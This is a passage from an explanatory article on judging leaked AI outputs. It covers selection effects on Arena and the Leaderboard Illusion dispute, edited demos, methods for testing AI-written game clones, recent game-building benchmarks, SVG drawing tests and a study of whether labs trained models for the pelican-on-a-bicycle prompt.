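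Asking the poster about their retries is therefore not enough, because the relevant number of attempts includes every one that might have reached the same audience. If a thousand users each post the best of ten, the most impressive result is the best of 10,000 and will be almost four standard deviations above the average. On Arena, visitors vote on an unreleased model's answers at least a thousand times before its rating settles, and perhaps a handful of those answers end up on social media.

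If a model has no chance of producing a working 3D city, a million attempts won't help. Retries also help less than they would if each attempt were independent, because a model that misunderstands a prompt once will often misunderstand it again. A selected output can therefore be good evidence of what a model sometimes does but poor evidence of what it usually does. Both matter to forecasters, because a model that can build a game only once in a thousand tries won't replace many programmers.

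The best remedy is to run the prompt again. If the success rate p is really 5%, a single new attempt will succeed one time in 20, and three new attempts will all succeed one time in 8,000. These figures hold however carefully somebody selected the original, provided that the person who reruns the prompt reports every result. Rerunning takes a few minutes with a stealth model on an open platform, but may be impossible with an anonymous model.

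### Selection by developers

Developers select too, when they test several checkpoints on Arena before a launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 audit of the site, tried to count these private variants. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena. The team collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, plus another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

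The count relies on the models' descriptions of themselves, though the researchers assigned a variant to a company only if its answers consistently named that company. False self-descriptions often name Google, so the figure for Meta is probably more reliable than the one for Google.

After testing the 27 variants, Meta made one model public, and it took second place on the leaderboard, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Meta had customized this model to appeal to human voters. When people noticed, the site's operators published more than 2,000 of its battles so that anyone could read the answers voters had preferred. In their statement on Willison's blog, they also said they would add the publicly downloadable version of Llama 4.

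How much does a developer gain by testing many variants? The answer depends on how Arena computes its ratings. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that voters prefer model i to model j with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Arena chooses the model strengths that best fit the votes and converts them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On this scale, a model 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of their battles, and one 100 points ahead should win about 64%.

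*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200. The researchers estimated each variant's rating from simulated battles and kept the highest. With 20 variants, the highest rating was about 50 points above what a developer would get without private testing. (A summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants, which doesn't fit the main text.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants while the rival submitted only one.

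The researchers also tried it on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

### Arena's reply

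Arena disputed six of the paper's claims. Its objections to the estimated score gain matter most here because they separate two effects that people easily confuse.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, correctly points out that the original simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution and reported the highest, without simulating any battles. The size of the gain therefore depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed, just as the best drawing in the example above would score 80 instead of 65 if the standard deviation were 20 instead of 10. The current version of the paper describes simulated battles, which answers part of the objection, but the gain still depends on how much the researchers let the variants differ.

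Arena's other technical objection is better. A developer who chooses the variant with the highest rating may get one that really is better or one that was lucky with its voters. Arena considers choosing a better variant legitimate, since a benchmark should help people find the best model. To estimate the effect of luck, it simulated entering the same model many times and found a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

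A rough calculation gives a result close to Arena's figure. If a model plays n battles against opponents of equal strength, the typical random error in its rating is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 attempts is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so luck should add about 14 points. With 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's current policy, luck would add about 25 points, which is enough to change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard but not to make a mediocre model look like a breakthrough.

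So most of the 50 points in the paper's simulation must come from real differences between variants. That makes private testing mostly harmless for somebody who just wants the model that voters like best. It's less harmless when people compare companies, because a developer who submits 27 variants has more chances than one who submits a single model. A variant can also be better at pleasing voters without being better at much else, which was the problem with Llama 4 and one that more votes wouldn't have fixed.

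Arena also rejected the test with identical copies because the uncertainty ranges of their ratings overlapped. It was right that a 17-point gap between two copies is ordinary noise. The ranges for the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B also overlap, but only just. However, the researchers wanted to show that a developer could submit a model twice and keep the higher score, and they never claimed that the identical copies differed in quality. Two submissions are too few to measure how much this raises a score.

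Whether the policy was secret depends on what it covered. Arena had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, so private testing was no secret. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which the earlier rules evidently hadn't made clear. The researchers also saw no private models from academic labs. Everyone may have had the same right, as Arena claimed, but some developers seem not to have known about it.

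Another objection concerned training data. To measure how much developers gain from the conversations that Arena shares with them, the researchers trained a small model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. The model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that the experiment had used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, and not the live site with its human voters. The correction is fair, and the experiment is not grounds for expecting a 112% gain on Arena itself. But the questions came from Arena's users, and the same training didn't improve the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Training on Arena's data can apparently make a model better at the kind of question Arena's users ask without making it better overall.

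The remaining factual dispute seems to be over what counts as an open model. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, because the lower figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download but whose training data and code are not public. The current version of the paper counts such models separately from fully open ones, and together the two groups had 38.6% of the data.

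### What Arena has changed

Arena acted on some of the criticism within a month. Its policy of 27 May 2025 explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants (LMArena, 2025). If a developer had tested more than ten in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July, to share all the votes behind the leaderboard.

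Arena dropped the threshold of ten and introduced the current "preliminary" mark in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Waiting for new votes deals with lucky scores for the same reason that rerunning a prompt does. The new votes come after the developer has chosen a variant, so they don't favor one that got lucky the first time. However, Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

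The rule on matching models is aimed at cases like Llama 4. If a developer puts a score on the leaderboard before release and the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

Arena hasn't adopted the two reforms that would help outsiders most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the score of every private variant and limiting how many a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena still sends private results only to the developer, and the only limit on testing is the site's capacity. It has arguably gone backwards on sharing data, since it now says it releases "a fraction of the data".

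People who follow anonymous models on Arena therefore can't tell how many other variants a developer is testing alongside a given one. This affects leaked drawings and games as well as ratings. If a developer is testing 20 variants, users will share outputs from the ones that draw best, and may take them as a preview of the next release. But the developer may prefer another variant because it is cheaper to run, safer or better at coding. Even if the developer chooses the variant that users liked, it may be the one that is best at impressing people at a glance.

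### Staged and edited demonstrations

Unlike selection, which leaves the chosen output as the model made it, editing changes what viewers see. The best-known example is a Google video from December 2023, in which the first Gemini model appeared to watch a person draw and play with objects, and to comment aloud in real time. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts, and had shortened the delays and the answers. The answers came from Gemini, but the video made it look as if the model could follow live video and hold a spoken conversation, abilities the demonstration hadn't tested.

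The changes to Neon Palms were milder. 爱范儿 says that the benchmark still records quite a few errors in the game, while the video shows the later version, with visual fixes and a showcase mode. A showcase mode can keep the camera away from unfinished streets, whether or not anybody meant to hide them, so a viewer would have to play the game to find out if there are any.

Small edits can make this kind of evidence misleading. Willison needed only two short prompts to remove the giant eyeballs from Moonlight & Mayhem. If Willison had posted a video of the repaired game and called it one-shot, few people would have doubted the claim, and the video would have hidden the clearest sign that the agents couldn't reliably check their own work.

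In a leaked video, it's worth looking for cuts, changes of speed and a camera that never goes where the player might want to go. A continuous recording from the prompt to somebody playing the game is better evidence, though it still doesn't show the discarded attempts. A code repository can also help, because it usually keeps a dated list of changes. The list for Raccoon Heist has seven entries, all made by the model. A poster can rewrite or delete such a list, but one that shows three days of work is hard to reconcile with a claim that the game took ten minutes.

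## Testing a game clone

If the poster shares the code, anyone can play the game, and an analyst can learn far more from half an hour of play than from watching the video again. Clones are also easier to judge than original games, because many people already know how Tetris or Minecraft should behave.

### What a working game requires

A typical video game repeats the same cycle about 60 times a second. The program reads the player's input, updates the world, checks which objects have touched, and draws the next picture. A model that writes a game has to get at least six things right:

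- input: each key does what it should, even when the player holds down two at once
- camera: the view follows the player without passing through walls or showing the edge of the world
- collision: objects stop, bounce or break when they meet, at any speed
- shared state: all parts of the program agree on what has happened, so a dead enemy stops shooting and an open door stays open
- scoring: points, lives and the conditions for winning follow the rules
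- levels: the game moves from one stage to the next, carries over the right things and restarts cleanly

A game can fail most of these and still look fine in a video. Suppose a ball travels at 1,200 pixels a second. At 60 frames a second, it moves 20 pixels per frame, so if the program checks only the ball's position in each frame, the ball can jump over a wall 10 pixels thick. The same code seems to work when the ball is slower.

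Mistakes in shared state are even easier to miss. A Minecraft clone usually calculates its landscape from a formula, which is how a short program can produce an endless world. The formula doesn't include holes the player digs, so the program has to store those changes separately and reapply them when the player comes back. If the model's code doesn't do this, a hole closes once the player has walked far enough away, but a video of somebody flying over the hills won't show the mistake. *GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of faults that appear only when someone plays the game, such as enemies that do nothing and goals that the player can't reach.

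Most of the games people post run in a web browser, which makes the model's job easier. The browser already handles the keyboard, mouse, sound and display. Three.js, a free code library, supplies cameras, lights, shadows and basic 3D shapes, and other libraries can calculate collisions. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) recommends telling models to use Three.js because it works so well, and Claude Fable 5 chose it for the raccoon game without being told to. The web is also full of tutorials and example games that use these libraries, so a model has probably seen many of them in training.

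Familiar rules also make a clone easier to build. The four-word prompt "Make a Minecraft clone" stands for a long specification that the model has already learned. Turning that knowledge into a working program still takes skill. Kobsik points out that the prompt for a snowboarding demo doesn't explain how a board slides over snow, so the model has to supply that itself. But a clone of a famous game is weaker evidence of capability than an equally large program with rules nobody has written about.

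### The inspection procedure

The first step is to get the code and play the game. While it loads, the browser's network panel lists every file the game fetches, which shows whether the pictures, sounds or parts of the program came from somewhere else. It's useful to repeat what the player did in the video and then do something the video left out, such as turning around.

The tester should next try edge cases, such as running into corners, pressing two keys at once, and losing on purpose to see whether the score resets to zero on restart. In a Minecraft clone, they should dig a hole, walk away and return to see whether it is still there. A 120 Hz screen helps if one is available, because a badly written game will run at double speed on it. The tester should then play to the end, or for at least an hour if the game has no end. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026)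 recalls that the better of the two raccoon games, the one from GPT-5.6 Sol, became dull after 90 seconds, which a one-minute clip would not have shown.

The third step is to change a rule. An analyst who has only the code can alter one number, for example by making a Tetris board 14 squares wide instead of ten. The whole game adapts if the program is well organized, but in a poorly organized one the pieces still stop at the board's old edge. An analyst who can also use the model should ask it for a variant that no tutorial covers, such as Tetris in which gravity turns by 90 degrees after every completed line. If the model handles ordinary Tetris well but fails at this, it may have relied on remembered code. The variant may also just be harder, so it helps to give a released model the same request.

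The analyst can then search for near-copies, since models can memorize code that appears often in their training data. *GameXpert-Bench* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this from a trial of a bug-fixing test on 50 open-source games. The team worried that a model could "repair" a well-known game by recalling the original code, so they switched to unpublished games. An analyst can search public code for details that two programmers are unlikely to invent independently, such as odd function names, comments, unusual constants and the exact layout of a level. The program's structure is worth comparing too, since a model may have changed the names.

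A copy needn't look like its source. In October 2026 Willison released Battle Drones, a strategy game written by Claude Opus 5.5, under an open license. By the next day, Willison reports, Gabriel Turpin had turned it into Panache, a game set in France around 1900, with airships, steam-powered machines and a new animated introduction. Turpin mostly changed the appearance and left the rules much the same, but somebody comparing videos might take the two for unrelated games.

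Games with secret source code can be copied too. The independent developer Popcar, whom Willison quotes, describes a wave of people using AI to decompile games, often to make an old game run in a browser. Decompiling recovers readable code from a finished program. A suspiciously faithful clone could have been made this way, and a code search won't reveal the copying unless somebody has published the recovered code. Decompiling a game is also impressive, but it's a different ability from writing one.

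The last step is to run the same prompt on released models to get the public baseline. A user called Chetaslua did this in the summer of 2026 with a Roman siege weapon that Opus 5 had built. According to Kobsik, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both produced a recognizable weapon, but with fewer working parts.

One run per model isn't enough. If a released model fails n times in a row, the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with those failures (at the usual 95% confidence level) is

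1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every independent attempt fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is 63% after three attempts, 26% after ten and about 10% after thirty. So someone who tries a prompt three times on a released model and gets three bad games hasn't shown that the model can't make a good one, or even that it usually fails.

The harness has to match as well. In *GameRecreationBench* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), several models recreated 100 games. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 46.2 in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 51.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. That 5.3-point difference is larger than the 3.3-point gap between the first and third of the seven systems compared.

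| Step | What a good result rules out | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Get the code and play it | A faked or edited video | Faults that take longer to appear |
| Try edge cases and a full session | A game that works only along one path | Copied code, or repairs by a person |
| Change a rule and ask for an unfamiliar variant | Simple recall of a known game | Many attempts, or a very large budget |
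| Search for near-copies | A close copy of public code | A copy of private or decompiled code |
| Rerun the prompt on released models | An output that public models produce often | Rare successes by public models |

### Two card games from METR

In March, METR (2026) published a researcher's note that shows how much an inspection can miss. The researcher was looking for tasks too hard for AI and chose two popular card games to clone. In Slay the Spire, players fight their way up a tower while building a deck. In Balatro, they score poker hands, and special joker cards change the scoring. The researcher thought an experienced engineer would need a few months to build even simplified versions, and didn't expect a model to manage it.

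The simplified versions ran in a terminal, with text instead of graphics. They left out saved games, unlockable content, three of Slay the Spire's four characters and all but one of Balatro's 15 decks. The researcher gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 in a very simple harness with internet access and a limit of 60 million tokens. Slay the Spire took about 26 million tokens and cost around $20, while Balatro took 4.4 million and cost around $6.

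The researcher played each game for about two hours and was surprised to find both mostly playable. Combat in Slay the Spire felt "very recognizable", and the researcher could reach and defeat the final boss with some cheats to save time. Some intricate rules of Balatro also worked, including one that makes a joker stronger each time a lucky card triggers.

The clones had many faults, though. In the Slay the Spire clone, the map didn't make clear which rooms were connected, slimes split at the wrong moment, and a boss called the Time Eater lacked the ability that gives it its name. The shop let players remove two cards when the rules allow one, and the game offered starting bonuses that don't exist in the original. In the Balatro clone, an upgrade that should guarantee one card of a certain kind turned every card in the pack into that kind, and The Fool card did nothing. Apart from the map,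 few of these faults would bother a viewer who had never played the originals.

On 27 July the researcher added an update reporting that a closer look at the Slay the Spire clone had found more moderately serious problems, mostly ones that take a while to appear or that only an experienced player would notice. The researcher's impression was that models' work often looks good at first but "worse and worse upon deeper examination", whereas a first look at a person's work is more informative. A plausible reason is that people play a game constantly while building it and have found many of the deeper bugs by the time its surface is polished, while a model can produce a polished surface without playing much.

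The note records one person's judgment, without a fixed scoring system. It discloses that the Balatro clone the researcher reviewed was a second attempt, made with clearer instructions after the first had an awkward interface. When the researcher then asked for complete versions of both games, the first run of each was disappointing. Slay the Spire had obvious faults in how players progress and unlock content, and a broken interface made Balatro unplayable. The same model could look astonishing or mediocre depending on how much of the original game the prompt asked for.

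### Three benchmarks

Three groups have since tested models on much larger numbers of games. In June 2026, Luo and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness on 140 written descriptions from 15 families of games, such as platformers, puzzles and horror. For each description, the agent had to build a complete 2D game in Godot, a free game engine, and supply recordings of key presses and mouse clicks that demonstrated the game. A program replayed these inputs, and an AI judge scored the resulting video against a hidden checklist.

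The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 41.5 out of 100. It got 55.3 for mechanics, 42.8 for clear visual feedback, 39.5 for depth of content and 36.9 for art. Content and art make up 70% of the total, but this lowers the score only slightly, since equal weights would give 43.6. The high standard probably matters more, because a game had to look ready to publish to get full marks. Some of the lowest scores also have little to do with making games. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 2.2, largely because it often failed to supply usable recordings.

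*GameXpert-Bench*, published in August, includes a test closer to what people do on social media. Fifteen models each received 97 short descriptions and an empty folder, and built browser games in Claude Code. An automated tester read the code and ran each game to check its core features ("completeness") and extras ("richness"), while people rated how it looked and how it felt to play. Claude Opus 5 came first with 79.7 out of 100. All 15 models did better on completeness than on richness, with averages of 77.5 and 46.1. Chen and colleagues built the checklists from features that turned up in the models' own games, so a high completeness score means that a game had what AI-written games of its kind usually have, which is a lower standard than matching a professional game.

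The 44 games in 3D are the most relevant to leaked clips. They scored 8.8 points lower than the 2D games on completeness but only 2.4 points lower on visual quality. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contained different games, but it suggests that moving to 3D damages how a game works more than how it looks.

Chen and colleagues also found that reading a game's code can't replace playing it. In 5.3% of about 43,000 checks, a feature was present in the code but failed or only partly worked when the game ran. The rate was 0.4% for Fable 5 and 17.3% for the lowest-ranked model, Seed-2.1-pro. In a separate test of improving existing games, MiniMax-M3 wrote a whole new interface but left out one closing tag, so the browser showed a blank page. Adding that tag by hand would have made the game presentable.

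Giving an unreleased model a broken game without saying what's wrong may reveal more than asking it for a new one. In another test, Chen and colleagues planted 19 to 27 bugs in each of 50 unpublished game levels. The models' scores spanned about 13 points when the prompt listed every bug, and about 38 points when the models had to find most of the bugs themselves. Opus 5 lost 7.6 points without the full list, while Hy3 lost 32.8.

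In *GameRecreationBench*, published in November, agents had to recreate 100 open-source games, 48 of them in 3D, by playing them. They saw the screen and could use the keyboard and mouse, but had no access to the code. An AI judge compared recordings of the original and the copy in the same situations, using about a hundred criteria per game. GPT-6 Astra did best with 55.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 52.7 and Gemini 4 Argon with 51.8. A second AI judge gave scores about 6 points higher but ranked the systems in the same order.

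GPT-6 Astra earned 69.9% of the available points in the opening of each game and 45.7% in the rest. For each of the seven systems, 64% to 75% of the lost points were for things entirely missing from the copy, such as a later level or another mode.

The models seem to have built only the beginning of a game mainly because they hardly played. For the typical game, the longest continuous stretch of play lasted between 21 and 144 seconds, depending on the system, and in 691 of 700 runs the agent itself decided that it had finished. The four leading systems rebuilt about 90% of the gameplay they had encountered. A model that clones Minecraft draws on what it has read about the game, so a lack of play wouldn't limit it in the same way. Fine details were still difficult in the benchmark. Rules that involve exact numbers lost 15.9% of their points to mistakes, compared with 9.6% for other rules.

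| | Luo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Task | 140 2D games from written descriptions | 97 browser games from written descriptions | 100 games recreated by playing them |
| Best score | 41.5 | 79.7 | 55.1 |
| Leading models tested | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
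| Newer models not tested | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Neon |

The best scores aren't comparable, because the tasks and marking differ so much. Art was the weakest category for the best agents in June, and in November every system did worst on matching the original's appearance and on starting, ending and moving between levels. These results don't support the common view that AI-written games look better than they play. The more consistent finding is that the core idea usually works, but the player soon runs out of levels, modes, enemies or things to do. Short clips are particularly bad at showing this.

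### What a video can still show

Without the code, an analyst can't play the game, change its rules or search for copies. There may be no code. Some AI systems, such as Google's Genie 3, generate an interactive scene one image at a time, and Kobsik notes that their output exists only as video. A recording from one of these systems could look like a recording of a game that a language model wrote.

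A video is more informative when it shows the game's rules working, such as when the player places a block, leaves and finds it still there later, or when the score rises by the right amount after an unusual event. Losing and restarting is also a good sign, since game makers rarely put it in a trailer and AI-written games often get it wrong. Smooth movement through a beautiful landscape is little evidence of how well the rules work. An analyst who knows the original game can list every rule that the video shows working and every important rule that it doesn't show.

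The second list will usually be much longer. In the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, the opening of a typical game covered only 31% of the criteria, and METR's researcher missed faults even after two hours of play. A game shown in a 40-second clip may crash just after the clip ends, or a person may have fixed it before the recording.

Without the game's code, the only step the analyst can still take is to rerun the prompt. If the poster hasn't shared the prompt, the analyst can write a plausible one, ask several released models for the same game and record a similar clip from each. If any of these clips looks as good as the leaked one, the leaked clip is poor evidence of a new ability, whoever made it. If none does, the cause may be the analyst's prompt or harness, so the analyst should improve both before concluding that the unreleased model is better.

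### How quickly the baseline moves

These comparisons go out of date within months. Opus 4.7 had the best score in the benchmark by Luo and colleagues in June, but in August it came ninth of 15 in the test by Chen and colleagues, almost 18 points behind Opus 5. Opus 5 scored 22.4 points higher than Opus 4.8 for richness and 6.4 higher for visual quality, but only 0.4 higher for how the games felt to play. With that upgrade, clips could become much more impressive while the games were barely more enjoyable.

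Willison thinks this changed with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Willison wrote in October that models had long been able to make something that looked like a game, but that making a fun one had been much harder. Willison told Opus 5.5 to make Battle Drones a lot more fun, and the model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it. Willison had found the game dull but called the new version "deeply entertaining". Willison also enjoyed three other games made with Opus 5.5, including the tree game that took a single prompt, and found GPT-6 Astra not quite as good.

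This is one person's taste, and Willison says it wasn't an exhaustive study. First impressions of games can also change. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that Fable 5 "did a pretty good job" of the raccoon game, but by November recalled that it "played really poorly". On the other hand, Willison had told an audience in September that designing a fun game still took a human, so the change of mind went against Willison's own public view.

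Opus 5.5's score of 52.7 on the benchmark by Lu and colleagues doesn't contradict any of this. A model that designs its own game can choose rules it can program and leave out difficult features. A clone has to reproduce an existing game's rules, and every missing feature counts against it. Leaked clones and leaked original games therefore test somewhat different abilities, and a model could improve at one much faster than at the other.

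Graphics have improved just as quickly. Kobsik describes a comparison by a user called Chris, who asked Opus 5 for a car on a dirt road and got mud tracks, plants and layered lighting. A year earlier, Claude 4 Opus had produced flat blocks of color for the same kind of request. By November 2026, Willison counted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among those that had become really good at 3D modeling.

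A clip is informative only to the extent that the new model is more likely than the old ones to produce it. Suppose an unreleased model can make a certain kind of game four times in five, and the best released model only one time in fifty. An attempt by the unreleased model is then 40 times as likely to produce such a game as an attempt by the released one. If the next released model can do it three times in five, the ratio drops to about 1.3, and the clip is almost no evidence of which model made it.

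Minecraft clones are close to that point, because rebuilding Minecraft from a single prompt has become a popular informal test. Pankaj Kumar used Opus 5, a publicly available model, to make a clone with an endless world, 15 kinds of landscape, and both survival and creative modes, using 25 million tokens. A released model can now match a clip of blocky hills and a working pickaxe, which might have been startling in 2025. To stand out, a new clone would have to do something Kumar's can't, or do the same with far fewer tokens. The comparison also has to use the latest released models, since a baseline from August 2026 would already leave out Opus 5.5.

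## Testing a vector graphic

An analyst can check a leaked drawing faster than a leaked game, because there's nothing to play and the file may be only a few pages of text. It's harder to say what a good drawing shows about the model.

### How the code makes a picture

An SVG file places shapes on a grid. In each pair of coordinates, the first number is the distance from the left edge and the second is the distance from the top. Inside a web page, this code draws a simple bicycle:

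```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 120">
  <circle cx="50" cy="80" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="80" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <path d="M 50 80 L 78 40 L 132 40 L 92 80 Z" fill="none" stroke="red"/>
  <path d="M 78 40 L 92 80 M 132 40 L 150 80" fill="none" stroke="red"/>
</svg>
```

The two circles are wheels with a radius of 30, centered at (50, 80) and (150, 80). In a path, M moves the pen without drawing, L draws a straight line to the next point, and Z closes the shape. The first path runs from the rear hub up to the seat, forward to the handlebars, down to the pedals and back to the hub. The second path adds the tube below the seat and the fork that holds the front wheel.

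These numbers have to be consistent. The center of the front wheel appears twice, once in the circle and once at the end of the fork, so a model that moves the wheel 20 units to the right must move the end of the fork too, or it will miss the hub. A rider adds more constraints, since the feet have to land on the pedals and the wings have to reach the handlebars. A person drawing with a pencil would see a gap immediately, but a model that writes the file in one reply has to get every position right without seeing the picture.

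The order of the code matters too, because later shapes cover earlier ones. To put a leg on each side of the bicycle, a model has to draw the far leg, then the frame, then the near leg. Willison (September 2026) found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that GPT-6 Astra still didn't do this reliably below its highest reasoning setting.

Good drawings consist mostly of curves, which take more numbers to specify than straight lines. In a pelican drawn by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the black feathers at the wingtip begin with `M 420 175 C 440 182, 460 187, 470 190` (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). The curve starts at the first point and ends at the last, and the two points in between determine how it bends. A model can work out some of this geometry in its reasoning. While drawing another pelican, Claude Fable 5.1 calculated that the beak, at (484, 84), would run into the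 helmet, and made the helmet smaller (Willison, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*).

Some things are harder to express in SVG than others. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) tested models on 3,200 prompts about colors, shapes, textures, positions and numbers of objects. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, scored 90.5 out of 100 for giving objects the right colors, which takes a single word of code. It scored 82.4 for textures, which need extra shapes for every highlight, and 74.4 for placing things in front of or behind each other.

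### What the file shows

A screenshot of an SVG is just a picture, and could have come from anywhere. The file itself lets an analyst check several things.

The first thing to check is whether the SVG file contains an ordinary image. SVG has an `<image>` tag that can hold a photograph, or a picture from an image generator, encoded as a long block of letters and digits. The result may look like superb vector art on screen even though the model didn't draw it.

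Tracing is harder to spot. A tracing program turns a picture into SVG by drawing an outline around each patch of color. This typically produces hundreds of irregular paths with long decimal coordinates, and a wheel may be a dozen patches with no circle among them. Language models usually build a drawing from named parts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe a typical pattern in which a short comment comes before the few lines that draw each part. But anyone can ask a model to tidy a traced file and add comments, so neat code doesn't prove that a drawing wasn't traced.

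Deleting a part is a better check. If the analyst removes the pelican's near leg, a drawing built from whole objects will show the bicycle frame continuing where the leg was. A traced picture will often have a hole there, because the original image didn't show what was behind the leg.

An analyst can also search for near-copies, as with a game. Searching for the coordinates as text won't work if someone has resized the drawing, since doubling its size doubles every number. Scaling the suspect drawing and the public icons to the same size and comparing their shapes works better. The search matters more for an Xbox controller, which many people have drawn as an icon, than for a pelican on a bicycle.

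The file doesn't show how much work went into it. In July 2026, Kimi K3 used 16,658 tokens to draw a pelican, and 13,241 of them were reasoning, so about four-fifths of the tokens don't appear in the code. Knowing where a drawing came from can help a little. Willison (2026) noted in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* that Google AI Studio doesn't display SVG drawings to the model, so the model can't spot its own visual mistakes without help. If that was already true in 2025, the controllers from AI Studio's side-by-side tests were drawn without the model seeing them, which makes them more impressive than the same drawings from a harness that lets the model look at its work and correct it.

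### The pelican and the controller

In October 2024, Willison gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) said the choice came from a fondness for pelicans and a belief that no such SVG files existed yet for models to learn from. The second reason made it a decent test, because training data includes plenty of pelicans and bicycles, but a model has to work out how to draw one riding the other. The early results were crude. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew two circles joined by a triangle, with a gray oval on top and a beak like a banana.

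The test started as a joke about how hard it is to compare models. Willison repeated it with successive major releases, and the drawings became a regular part of discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

People who posted leaks preferred drawings of game controllers. On 2 October 2025, a user posted a drawing of a PlayStation 4 controller and attributed it to Gemini 3.0 Pro. BGR's *Leak Says Google Might Release The Gemini 3.0 Model On October 22* reported the drawing but warned that nobody could verify where such images came from. An Xbox version circulated the same month. By February 2026, the controller test was familiar enough that a user tried it on the next unreleased Gemini checkpoint, asking for a controller "as nicely done as you can", according to TestingCatalog's *A new Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint spotted in A/B testing* (2026).

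A controller is a good subject for a striking post because everyone knows where the buttons go and can see at once if one is missing. But it's a single common object, which makes it weak as a test of ability. Willison's pelican prompt was meant to avoid that weakness by asking for an unlikely combination. The controller prompt also asked for a drawing "as nicely done as you can", which invites shading and detail, while Willison's prompt doesn't. Fable 5.1's best pelican had less flair than one from Gemini 3.7 Flash, but Willison pointed out that the prompt hadn't asked for flair. So it isn't fair to compare a leaked controller with what an older model draws from a plainer prompt.

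People cared about these drawings because they expected them to predict other abilities. TestingCatalog wrote in autumn 2025 that skill with complex SVGs had "historically signaled strong coding and engineering performance". But in a discussion of Lamers's post reproduced on frontpage, a news aggregator, the user Topfi objected that AI Studio's side-by-side tests give only one answer to one prompt, which may reveal something about speed and how well the model follows instructions, but nothing about how it handles several files or uses tools.

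### Did developers train for the pelican?

Once the test was famous, people suspected that AI companies were training for it. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a company that did this would get caught, because its model would draw good pelicans on bicycles and noticeably worse animals on other vehicles. The best pelicans at the time still looked awful, which was further evidence against the suspicion. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that OpenAI did this, saying "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that it doesn't keep adjusting its models to raise their drawing scores.

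Willison had only spot-checked other animals. In July 2026, Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did it systematically, in five steps.

1. Castillo chose eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) and six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat), which make 48 prompts.
2. Seven models drew each prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 images. They were GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max and Grok 4.5. Castillo requested the same reasoning effort from each.
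3. If a file was missing or broken, Castillo asked again, which happened only 11 times.
4. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5. The average of the three was the image's score.
5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recorded which way each animal faced and what else was in the picture.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. The low rank seems to count against the theory that companies trained for this prompt, but bicycles are hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of them. A company could have trained its model on pelicans and bicycles, and the model could still draw a cat on a skateboard better than a pelican on a bicycle.

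To allow for difficulty, Castillo fitted a regression, which splits each score into parts:

score = lab + pair + pelican boost + bicycle boost + pelican-on-bicycle boost + error

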